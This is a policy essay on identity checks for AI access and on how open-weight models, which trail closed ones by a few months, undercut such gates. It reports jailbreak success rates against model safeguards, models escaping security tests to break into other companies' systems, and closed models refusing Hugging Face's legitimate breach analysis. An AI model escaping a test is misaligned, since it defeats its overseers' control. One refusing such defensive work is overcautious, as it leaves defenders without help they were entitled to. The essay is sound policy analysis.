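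Attackers may not need to alter the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI found similar gaps in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

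A developer can instead weaken a dangerous skill before it publishes the weights. For example, Moonshot AI deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, according to Maier (2026). This should hold up better than a refusal, because a user who removes the refusals still has a model that is bad at the task, though someone with enough skill and data might restore part of the ability through further training.

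### How far open models trail closed ones

To measure the lag, researchers usually take an open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored about as well, and count the time between the two releases.

Epoch AI estimates that the average lag in general ability since January 2026 is four months, based on an index that combines many tests. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. CAISI has found longer lags. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in the spring. It judged GLM-5.2, from June, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

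*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, comparing each open model with the best closed model available to the public. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had been 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

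AISI tested models' cybersecurity skills with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the main simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.3 then became the strongest open model in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch AI's cyber index to measure its lag.

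| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |
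| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The evidence conflicts on whether open models lag less in cybersecurity. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that they do, and Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. Timing is one likely reason for the conflict. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that this didn't predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

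Kimi K3 had not repeated them by July. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on AISI's simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. The best models took full control in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

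GLM-5.3 came much closer a month later. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On this one skill, an open model had nearly matched a restricted one in less than five months. Epoch AI's longer estimate of the lag comes from an index that covers more than one test.

Published tests may also overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. CAISI saw a similar pattern in GLM-5.2. Z.ai had described the model as better at coding than Opus 4.7, but it scored well below the earlier Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

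None of these measurements shows how long the lag is in biology. CAISI checked whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, but that is better evidence about its safeguards than about its skill. A regulator therefore can't assume that a restriction in biology would last as long as one in cybersecurity.

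### What a gate on closed models buys

Suppose a developer limits a closed model's dangerous new ability to vetted customers from the first day. If an open-weight model matches that ability L months later, attackers can switch to the open model, so the restriction protects for at most L months. If the restriction starts a month late, it protects for at most L − 1 months.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives the lowest estimate. After Kimi K3 appeared, he wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The highest estimate, ten months, comes from the private tests.

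| Estimate of the lag | Longest protection | If the gate starts a month late |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk: a matter of weeks | A few weeks | Little or none |
| Raschka's lowest for 2026: 64 days | About 2 months | About 1 month |
| AISI, for cyber: 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Private tests, upper end: 10 months | 10 months | 9 months |

The 64-day figure is a poor guide to cybersecurity because it measures general ability, and Moonshot had weakened the model's hacking skills. A developer can also lengthen the delay a little. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and let selected security partners test it first.

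Each new ability is also gated for its own L months, so a gate that developers apply to every new model always covers the newest abilities, even as older ones become freely available. How much this helps depends on how much closed models improve during the lag. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and added that "the months are denser now", so a shorter lag can still mean a larger difference in ability.

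### The substitution argument

Critics of KYC argue that strict checks on closed models send users to open ones. A criminal who can't pass the check downloads a model, and so does an honest researcher who doesn't want to hand over a passport. The closed provider no longer sees either user's requests, so it can't spot the criminal's pattern or give investigators a log.

Open models are already good enough to attract honest users. The security firm Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Open models are also cheaper. One long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

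According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models, had open weights. Price could explain this, so it doesn't show that identity checks drove anyone away from closed models. These developers also reach the models through hosts, which can check their identities, so only users who run private copies avoid such checks completely.

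A hypothetical example shows when identity checks could backfire. Suppose 100 attackers want to use a closed model. Monitoring leads to the arrest of 40 before they do harm, and the other 60 succeed. Now suppose the provider adds an identity check that turns away 90 of them. Ten of those give up, and 80 move to private copies of an open model, where nobody monitors them. Of the ten who pass the check, monitoring catches four and six succeed.

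If the open model is just as useful to attackers, 86 succeed instead of 60, and the check has made things worse. If the open model lets each attacker do only half as much harm, the total is equivalent to 46 full attacks (6 + 80 × 0.5), and the check has helped. The check makes no difference to total harm when the open model lets each attacker do about two-thirds as much.

The result also depends on what happens to the people the monitor catches. If the provider only bans them, all 40 could move to the open model too. If the models are equally useful, the total would then be 100 without the check and 90 with it. The argument against checks is therefore strongest where monitoring leads to arrests or stops people in some other lasting way.

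### How much the delay helps defenders

Supporters of checks reply that the most dangerous abilities have so far appeared first in closed models. They argue that a temporary barrier is enough if defenders can repair their systems before open models catch up. Project Glasswing is the best example, because its partners used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

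Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the affected computers are patched. Suppose a vetted team finds a flaw in a hospital scanner one month after a restricted model is released. The manufacturer finishes a patch in month three, and the hospital installs it in month six. If a comparable downloadable model appears in month seven, the hospital has installed the patch a month before attackers can use that model. If it appears in month four, attackers have two months to use the flaw.

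Open models can make that interval more dangerous. The Firefox browser's source code is public, so an attacker can study a security fix as soon as the programmers publish it. According to an October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

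Supporters of checks also point out that running large open models takes expensive hardware and skill. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models, describes Kimi K3 as open but says most people who have a copy can't run it. The best open models that fit on a single server or chip score noticeably lower than the largest ones, so an attacker with only a home computer is further behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year.

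That protection is weaker against people with money or expertise, who can rent the hardware. Some attacks need little of either. Anthropic's researchers used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to combine two known browser flaws into one exploit. The work took 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Kumari. The researchers were specialists, so a beginner might have needed much longer or failed.

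### Marginal risk

Both sides are arguing about marginal risk, which is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

Suppose 5 percent of attacks by beginners succeed with a search engine and ordinary hacking software, 15 percent with the best open model, and 18 percent with a new closed model. The closed model raises the success rate by 13 percentage points over ordinary tools, but by only 3 over the open model. A perfect identity check on the closed model could therefore lower the success rate by at most 3 points, because anyone refused access could still use the open model.

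The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish weights. The first open model in the example added 10 points. A second one with equal ability adds almost nothing, so its developer can fairly say that publishing it makes little difference. But if five developers in turn each publish a model 2 points better than the last, every release looks minor and together they add another 10. A regulator that compares each model only with the latest free alternative will miss this total increase. The regulator could also compare each model with the tools of a fixed year, as OpenAI does for biology.

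The release of GLM-5.3 did add some capability. On an Anthropic test of taking control of programs, it fully succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. That rate is low, but an attacker can try many targets and needs only one success.

### The 2024 report on open weights

The US government's main study of the question is a July 2024 report on open-weight models by the Commerce Department's NTIA. It assessed their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, test models against agreed warning signs, and act if the risks grew.

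The gap in general ability has not clearly narrowed since then. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, then the leading open-weight model, in the same month as the report. Raschka puts it 71 days behind the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

The ability that arrives after the delay has changed more. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed AISI's entire simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no defenders, so the result shows only that the model can attack small, weakly protected networks on its own once it has a way in. That is still the kind of concrete danger the NTIA wanted officials to watch for.

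The leading publishers of open models have changed too. Llama came from an American company, which Congress could have regulated. The strongest open models now come from China. Mistral, which published the weights of its Large 4 model in October, is French. If the United States had banned American companies from publishing weights this year, it would have stopped Amazon's Ergo but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher.

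Governments now do much of the monitoring that the NTIA recommended, but they don't always publish their results before a model's weights are released. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model became available to download, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 also came after the weights were public. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service first, and the British and American institutes published their findings on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

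## Where could checks still apply to open-weight models?

Few people own the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so most users depend on a company that does. That company can check its customers much as the developer of a closed model can. A government could also require checks before the developer publishes the weights, or when someone orders a material needed to do harm. A person who already has the weights and a machine to run them escapes all of these checks except the ones on materials.

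### Testing and staged release

A developer has full control of the weights until it publishes them. A rule could require it to test what the model can do with the safeguards removed, and to get permission before publishing any model above a capability threshold. These checks would not identify the model's future users, but they would cover all of them because nobody outside the developer would have a copy yet.

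*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several levels of openness. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already share sensitive data this way. Other researchers could use the model in a "sandbox", a closed environment where they can experiment but can't copy the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to release at any level.

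In a hypothetical staged release, a developer finds that its model gives beginners real help with virology. It offers the model through its own service for three months and watches for misuse. It then lets 200 laboratories use the model in a sandbox, and later allows 20 of them to download it. If the evidence is still reassuring, it publishes the weights. The developer can stop the release at any point before publication, but not afterwards.

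Model weights can leak even when a developer shares them only with vetted researchers. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum, where anyone could get them. A developer could give each laboratory a slightly different copy to trace a leak, but the leaked weights would still be public.

Researchers are also working on ways to lock the model file itself. Özcan and colleagues describe Deep-Lock, a method that might encrypt the weights so that only people with a key could modify the model. A developer could then give keys only to users it had identified. But a single keyholder could share the key or an unlocked copy. The technique is also at an early stage.

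Some developers already delay publishing their models' weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it launched the model. Both delays were voluntary, and anyone could download the weights afterwards.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the US government is wrong to leave open models out of its voluntary reviews. He points to Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt the model from the same tests.

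### Gated downloads

Most people get open weights from a repository, such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some developers there require users to log in, share their contact details, accept the terms and sometimes wait for approval before downloading a model. A KYC rule could add identity verification, at least for models above a capability threshold.

The repository would be responsible for the checks, perhaps together with the developer. It can record who downloaded which file and when, but not what they do with it. An investigator could use these records to find out whether a suspect had downloaded a particular model, and a developer could use them to warn everyone who had downloaded its model about a newly discovered flaw.

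A check on downloads fails once a single copy is available elsewhere. One person who passes the check can share the file through a peer-to-peer network, where no company screens users. The size of the file doesn't prevent this. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

Altered copies cause a similar problem on the repository itself. Hugging Face holds 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A gate on an original model would also have to cover its derivatives, including renamed or compressed copies.

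MacCarthy argues that a ban on dangerous open models would still be worthwhile. The US government can order American repositories and cloud companies to comply, and he expects the models to become as unattractive to ordinary users as stolen credit cards. His argument is good for ordinary users but weaker for ransomware gangs, many of which already buy stolen passwords on underground markets.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) says that a ban on downloads might not be lawful either. The restrictions Congress has passed apply to the government's own systems. For example, the annual defence bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days.

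### How much hardware a large model needs

A model can run at full speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the processors running it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) takes up about 1,000 GB if each parameter uses one byte. Processors with 80 GB of memory are common in data centres, and the model would need 13 of them. If the user compresses each parameter to half a byte, the weights take up 500 GB and fit on seven.

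| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | 80 GB processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, one byte per parameter | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| The same model, half a byte per parameter | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3, as published | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 20 |
| Kimi K2.5, heavily compressed | About 1 trillion | About 247 GB | 4 |
| Small model, half a byte per parameter | 8 billion | 4 GB | None; a laptop is enough |

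The size of the compressed Kimi K2.5 is from quochuydev's *Kimi K2.5*. Compression that heavy usually makes a model less accurate. The numbers in the table are minimums because the processors also need memory for the text they are working on.

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each piece of text, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This reduces calculation, but all the parameters have to be available because the next piece of text may need different ones.

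Suppose a processor costs $25,000 to buy or $3 an hour to rent. Twenty would cost $500,000 to buy, but only $2,880 to rent for a 48-hour weekend. A criminal group could easily afford the rental, so hardware costs won't stop it from using Kimi K3. But the price difference gives the group a strong reason to rent from a company, which can ask who its customers are.

Some people can avoid renting hardware. Sixteen desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each could hold Kimi K3's weights, and enthusiasts already link machines in this way. The model would run slowly, but a patient attacker might not mind. Small models can run on a laptop, so checks on rented hardware don't cover them at all. As small models improve, these checks will miss more of the abilities that worry governments.

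### Hosts

A company that hosts an open-weight model can log requests, add filters and suspend customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. A KYC rule could therefore give hosts the same duties as developers for equally capable models. Under such a rule, someone who wanted to write exploits and asked a host for GLM-5.3 without filters would have to pass the same checks as someone who asked OpenAI for a specialist cyber model.

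These duties would cover a large market. Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks host open models. The Manhattan Institute notes that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, which is one reason customers use these hosts.

Hosts didn't train the models they run, and a small host may not have anybody who can test a model for dangerous abilities or build a good filter. A government laboratory could test each major open model and publish the results, so that hosts would know which ones require checks. Hosts could also share filters.

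Developers could impose some of these duties by contract. Under Kimi K3's licence, companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute. Moonshot could use such agreements to require customer checks, but its reasons for the clause appear to be commercial, and smaller hosts don't need an agreement. GLM-5.3's MIT licence has no such condition, so only a law could cover every host in a country.

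Sharma describes an executive order that the Trump administration was reportedly considering this summer, which would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A host facing that risk would probably drop the models, because checking its customers wouldn't remove the liability. A KYC duty would instead let the host keep the models and refuse particular customers.

The main way around these checks would be to use a host in another country. Some of these hosts would advertise that they ask no questions, as some web-hosting companies already do. Resellers could also open accounts with honest hosts and pass on requests from customers they don't disclose, as they do with Claude. A customer who wanted to avoid the host's filters could rent bare servers and install the model on them.

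### Clouds that rent out computing power

A cloud company that rents out bare servers knows much less than a host. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what such companies could do for regulators. These companies could probably use their billing information and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware to work out how much computing power a job used and whether it was training a model or running one.

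Cloud companies can't see exactly what a customer is doing without access to the customer's code and data. A hospital that runs an open model to summarise medical notes and a gang that runs the same model to write exploits would both look like customers running a model on a few dozen processors. The cloud company would seldom know which model they were running.

A cloud company could try to detect whether a customer is storing an open-weight model by comparing stored files with a list of digital fingerprints. Heim and colleagues note that laws already require cloud companies to detect and report child sexual abuse material. Model weights are easier to disguise, because changing a single number gives the file a new fingerprint. A customer could also encrypt the file until it was needed.

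Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to keep records, verify what customers claim about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. Their plan concerned frontier customers, who spend tens of millions of dollars or more. Somebody who rents 20 processors for a weekend spends far less. To cover such renters, a government would have to require basic identity checks for small rentals too, as the Commerce Department proposed for foreign customers in 2024. The checks wouldn't reveal misuse as it happened, but they would give investigators a name if they later traced an attack to a rented server.

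The export rule that Commerce issued in November already pushes data centres abroad to check their largest customers. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes these checks as effectively mandatory. Exporters who ship advanced chips to a data centre should obtain its records on its customers, including whether Chinese owners control them. If the data centre refuses, Commerce will presume the exporter knew about a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

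The rule applies to data centres that give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a common AI processor with 80 GB of memory, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 758 H100s. A company could run 58 copies of a trillion-parameter model, with 13 processors each, before reaching it. The rule is therefore aimed at companies that train large models or serve many users, and wouldn't detect a criminal running one private copy.

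### Export controls and blacklists

Export controls can't retrieve weights that a developer has already published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Events since July suggest that computing power is one chokepoint and that a foreign government's control over its own developers could be another.

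*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. An Entity List designation could cut Moonshot's supply of chips, but it wouldn't remove the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded or make them harder to use.

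Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities on October 19 over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI. The case had nothing to do with who uses open models.

The November chip rule may have more effect. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre after officials announced the rule, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026). A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The same report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, says the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship model until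 early 2027 or later.

Such delays would make the protection from customer checks on closed models last longer. But they would also postpone the release of harmless models, and they wouldn't affect the versions people already have.

China has proposed controls on the weights themselves. On October 16, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft covers a model that meets any one of these tests:

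- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a mainstream evaluation, which could measure overall performance, a specialised ability or even how many people use it.

The compute threshold would have had no immediate effect, because no Chinese model released by October 20 had crossed it. Four had crossed the size threshold, including Kimi K3, but a developer could stay below it by building a smaller model. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November, has 750 billion parameters, although the company says it performs as well as models with two to three trillion. The ranking test could still cover GLM-5.4, but the draft doesn't specify which organisations' rankings count.

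China's draft AI export controls exempt weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish new models before the rule becomes final. The draft also leaves out access through websites, apps and APIs, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). If regulators refused a licence to export a model's weights, foreigners could still use the model through the developer's service, where the developer could identify them.

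China's purpose seems to be mainly commercial and strategic. ChinaTalk sees the controls on leading models as a way to protect intellectual property, and Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply, but has not yet done so. A licence system built for those reasons might let a dangerous model through if publishing it served Chinese interests.

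### Checks at the point of harm

Some attacks need something that a model can't provide. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order DNA from a company that makes it. That company can check the customer without knowing which model, if any, the customer used.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare requested DNA sequences with databases of dangerous organisms. If a sequence matches, they ask who the customer is, where they work and why they need the DNA. Someone ordering to a rented flat would find these questions much harder to answer than a university virologist with an approved project would.

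These checks matter more as models improve. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. If someone runs an open model with similar expertise on a private machine, the DNA company may be the first business able to question that user.

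Customers can also evade these checks by splitting a dangerous sequence into short pieces and ordering them from several companies, or by choosing a company that doesn't check. Laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA. Biological design tools can suggest sequences that work like known dangerous ones but that screening software may not recognize. A rule that covered every DNA supplier, required them to share suspicious orders and included the makers of benchtop machines would close some of these gaps. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework relied mainly on conditions attached to research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

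Cyberattacks involve no purchase like a DNA order, where a supplier could check the customer, because an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. A ransomware gang has to turn its payment into ordinary money, often through a cryptocurrency exchange that must identify its customers. That check comes after the attack, so it can help police find the gang but can't prevent the damage.

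### A capable model published abroad

The hardest case for an American rule is a foreign company that publishes a model that is as large as Kimi K3 and can help a beginner break into a well-defended network. No American law applies to the company, and within a day people in dozens of countries have copies of the model.

| Point of control | Who has the duty | What they can see | What remains after publication abroad |
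|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developer | Test results, but no users | Nothing, unless the developer's own government required a test |
| Repository | Repository, perhaps with the developer | Accounts and downloads | Records and a small obstacle on domestic sites |
| Host | Company that runs the model | Customers, prompts and answers | Full checks at domestic hosts |
| Cloud | Company that rents out servers | Customers, payments and hardware use | Identity checks, but little knowledge of purpose |
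| Export control | Chip exporters and data centres | Buyers, customers and their owners | A possible delay to the developer's next model |
| Point of harm | Sellers of dangerous materials | The order and the buyer | Full checks, mainly useful in biology |

For this model, checks at hosts work best. They would catch people who want the easiest way to use it, probably including many beginners, the group most companies' cyber thresholds are meant to stop. A beginner who can't set up 20 processors would have to find a foreign host that doesn't check its customers and trust it with the details of a crime.

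A more skilled group could rent servers under a false company name or in a country without identity checks. The cloud company's records might help investigators later. A group with its own hardware would face no check, because breaking into a network requires no controlled material.

The result would be different if the same model were small enough to run on a laptop. Anyone who wanted to avoid checks could then run it without a host or cloud provider. Only a decision before release could have kept the model from these users, and the main defence left against cyberattacks would be to patch the software they might attack.

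### What an international agreement could add

An international agreement could bring back the check before release, which no country can impose on foreign developers by itself. Governments could agree to require developers to test any model above a certain size and to prohibit them from publishing its weights if it crosses a shared capability threshold. They could also require hosts in every member country to check customers, so that a person refused in one country couldn't simply open an account in another.

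Violations of a rule against publication would be easy to detect, because a developer can't release a model publicly without other governments finding out, whereas a training run can stay hidden for months. Those governments could then test the model. They couldn't undo the release, so the agreement would have to deter developers, for instance by threatening to exclude violators from members' markets.

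MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could cooperate on narrow technical dangers despite their trade disputes. Their police already work together against online scam centres and networks that share child sexual abuse material, and the two governments were due to begin talks on AI safety in September. He would make safety tests a condition for selling any model in the United States, so that Chinese developers would gain something from an agreement. This would affect companies that earn money from American customers, as Moonshot does through its API, but would matter less to a developer that only wanted people to use its weights.

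China officially supports open models. In July, President Xi Jinping urged other countries to seize the opportunity of open-source AI, according to the Atlantic Council, and welcomed a new World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding countries. He might reject an agreement that seemed designed to protect American companies. One that covered only a few exceptionally dangerous models would be easier to accept. China's own draft, which uses the same compute threshold as California's law, shows that it is willing to restrict some weights.

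Cloud checks also need other countries' support, because customers could move to places with weaker oversight. Heim and colleagues note that foreign governments may distrust a system that lets American companies collect information about customers using data centres around the world.

### The case against

Restrictions on open models can hurt defenders, as Hugging Face discovered in July. OpenAI's models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence included real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own hardware. Uren reports that it helped them go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days.

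Hugging Face could not have used GLM-5.2 if a rule had stopped Z.ai from publishing it. A rule requiring hosts to check their customers would not have prevented that use, because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines. The company could perhaps have arranged vetted access to a closed model in advance, but it would then have had to send sensitive data to an outsider during a break-in.

Özcan and colleagues propose reserving dangerous models for credentialed researchers. This could exclude many people who work alone, as the strictest trusted-access programmes already do.

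Small hosts would also find the duty expensive. Suppose a basic system of customer checks costs $200,000 a year. A host with $2 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of it on compliance, while one with $2 billion would spend 0.01 percent. Applying the duty only to models above the capability threshold would be better than exempting small hosts, because attackers would use the exempt hosts. A small host could then serve weaker models without checks, or pay a shared service to verify customers for the stronger ones.

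*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter signed by more than 230 companies and organisations, opposes broad restrictions on open models. The signatories include Hugging Face, Amazon, Together AI and Fireworks, which would have to carry out many of the checks. The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that open models help defenders and that a few closed providers would be single points of failure. The letter does not address whether hosts should identify their customers, so someone could agree with all of it and still support such a duty.

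Closed developers would gain most if open models became harder to publish or use. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every few months. Some of these companies say the opposite in public. OpenAI signed the letter, and Anthropic opposes blanket bans, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported.

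If the United States restricted only its own developers, the world would depend more on Chinese models. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes banning Chinese models because it expects a ban to invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. A KYC duty on hosts avoids part of this problem if it treats American and Chinese models of equal ability the same way.

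The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants American companies to publish more weights. Leading laboratories have asked Congress for antitrust protection so they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. The institute proposes that, in return, they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation, so that developers can plan around American models. Chinese models now account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5 percent for American models.

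This plan would keep the test before release and not try to identify users afterwards. It could improve security for honest businesses now building on Chinese models. In one government test, DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American models. But a criminal could remove the safeguards from an American open model too, or keep using a Chinese one. The plan also depends on finding models strong enough to compete with China's, safe enough to publish and not a threat to the developers' intellectual property. The institute believes such models exist but accepts that the range may be narrow.

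## What do identity rules cost in privacy, speech and competition?

The harm an identity rule does depends mostly on how many people it covers. Few people object when an AI company checks the records of a few hundred security firms. If every chatbot user had to show a passport, AI companies would hold many sensitive documents, some people would stop asking lawful questions, and people without an acceptable document would lose access.

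### The Cato Institute's eight premises

The Cato Institute lists eight premises behind KYC rules and argues that most of them do not hold for AI. It accepts the first, that Americans are generally free to do business and decide what records to keep. It tests the others on an imaginary company that wants a contract with an AI lab. The lab must ask how many accounts the company wants, what share of them will be used for cybersecurity work and what that work involves. It must also keep the company's logs for at least 30 days.

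A KYC rule depends on regulators being able to pick out the risky transactions. Cato objects that "cyber-related activity" could mean attacking a system to test it, researching flaws or installing patches. Officials worried about hacking would probably include routine work, and some firms would then avoid security projects. This objection is strong against a rule based on subject matter, but weaker against one that covers only customers who want something specific, such as working exploits for unknown flaws, from models above a capability threshold.

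The case for the rule also depends on milder measures being inadequate. Cato would first try heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger security practices, and says nobody has tested these rigorously enough to justify KYC. This objection applies to both narrow and broad rules. But Cato also notes that an American subpoena has little force in many of the countries where attackers live, which is a reason to doubt that heavier penalties would deter them.

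Another premise is that suppliers can tell which customers deserve investigation. Cato's objection that criminals will lie applies mostly to a broad rule. A supplier with a few hundred applicants can phone their employers and clients, but one with a hundred million users has to accept most of their answers unchecked.

Cato's objection about data may be its most important one for a narrow rule. A firm that describes its security work may reveal its product plans or its clients' unpatched flaws. A thief who stole thousands of these descriptions would learn which systems are weak and where. A narrow rule would create fewer records, but each would be more useful to an attacker, because the customers would be the people who test the security of hospitals and power companies. Suppliers already keep many prompts for their own reasons, so the rule would create only part of this risk.

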